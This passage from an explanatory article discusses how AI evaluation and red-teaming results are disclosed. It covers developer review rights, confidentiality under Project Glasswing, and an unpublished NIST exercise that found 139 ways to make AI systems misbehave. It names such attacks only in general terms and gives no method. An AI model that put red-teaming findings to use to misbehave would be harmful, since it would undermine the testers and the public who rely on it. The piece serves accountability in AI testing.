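| Canadian institute | AI evaluations in general | By default, as fully as possible | Dangerous data, attack details, some test questions |
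| International network | Automated tests, excluding red teaming | No rule | Test questions and answers, where contamination is a risk |

The Canadian exceptions do not cover trade secrets, though developers would want them to. Developers have a fair claim when a report would reveal how they trained a model, since that information would be useful to a competitor but not to a patient. However, a company can also claim confidentiality to hide an embarrassing fact.

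### Who can hold up a report

A developer can control publication through its contracts or its terms for outside researchers. Anthropic makes outsiders wait for its notice before they disclose a flaw, but it sets no deadline for giving that notice. Its reward programme has a similar rule. By contrast, maintainers who receive Claude's findings get a deadline of 30 or 45 days. A researcher who publishes without Anthropic's agreement may also lose the legal protection its policy offers.

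Testers sometimes ask for confidentiality themselves. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in software, under confidentiality agreements that limited what they could share. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had originally requested this, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. Anthropic relaxed the terms in May 2026. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had been privately pressing for wider sharing. A bank outside the programme might have been running the same faulty software as a bank inside it.

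Some review by the developer before publication is reasonable, because a tester may not recognise a trade secret or notice that a screenshot contains a password. But checking for confidential details is different from approving the conclusions. A fair contract could give the developer two weeks to object to particular passages, on grounds listed in advance, and let the tester publish if the developer did not reply. The tester would mark every removal and state whether it affected the findings. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came close to this.

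### A report that never came out

In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, and found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, Chowdhury's organisation, but never published the results, reportedly for political reasons (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). One participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group had written a report on its attacks, and hinted that it went unpublished because of the change of US administration in January 2025.

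The public learned about the findings from *Wired* in August 2025, ten months after the exercise. By then, new federal guidelines called for the same kind of testing. During those ten months, other testers did not have a report that could have shown them which methods worked.

The risk of misuse is a reason to remove details from a report, but rarely to withhold all of it. Even if all 139 attacks had been too dangerous to print, NIST could have published the method, the types of flaw and the number of attempts.

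The US government has since become more secretive about its own tests. In June 2026 it reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). It later declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). VandeHei says the administration has also rejected or pulled back several models without explaining why it keeps this scrutiny quiet. It may have had good reasons in each case, but voters cannot tell whether it was too strict, too lenient or unfair to one company.

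Outsiders know about the Arlington report only because people who took part talked about it. Organisers could make a missing report easier to notice by announcing each test before it starts. The international network similarly recommends that evaluators write down their planned experiments and draft the form of the report before they get the model.

### Reading a published result

Suppose the hospital announces that specialists tested its chatbot and "found no serious problems". A reader could not tell whether the filters were on, how long the test lasted, or whether anyone had checked its drug advice. The hospital might also have left out the worst finding.

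A more useful announcement would read something like this. The hospital paid four specialists to test the March version for 20 working days. They could read the system prompt and past conversations, and they ran each test with the filters on and off. They looked for leaks of patients' records and dangerous drug advice, but did not test languages other than English or conversations longer than a day. They tried 5,000 times to extract an invented patient's record and never succeeded. The hospital could remove personal data and passwords from the report but could not change its conclusions. It removed two passages, neither of which described a separate fault.

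Published numbers should also include a margin of error. In the Canadian institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.
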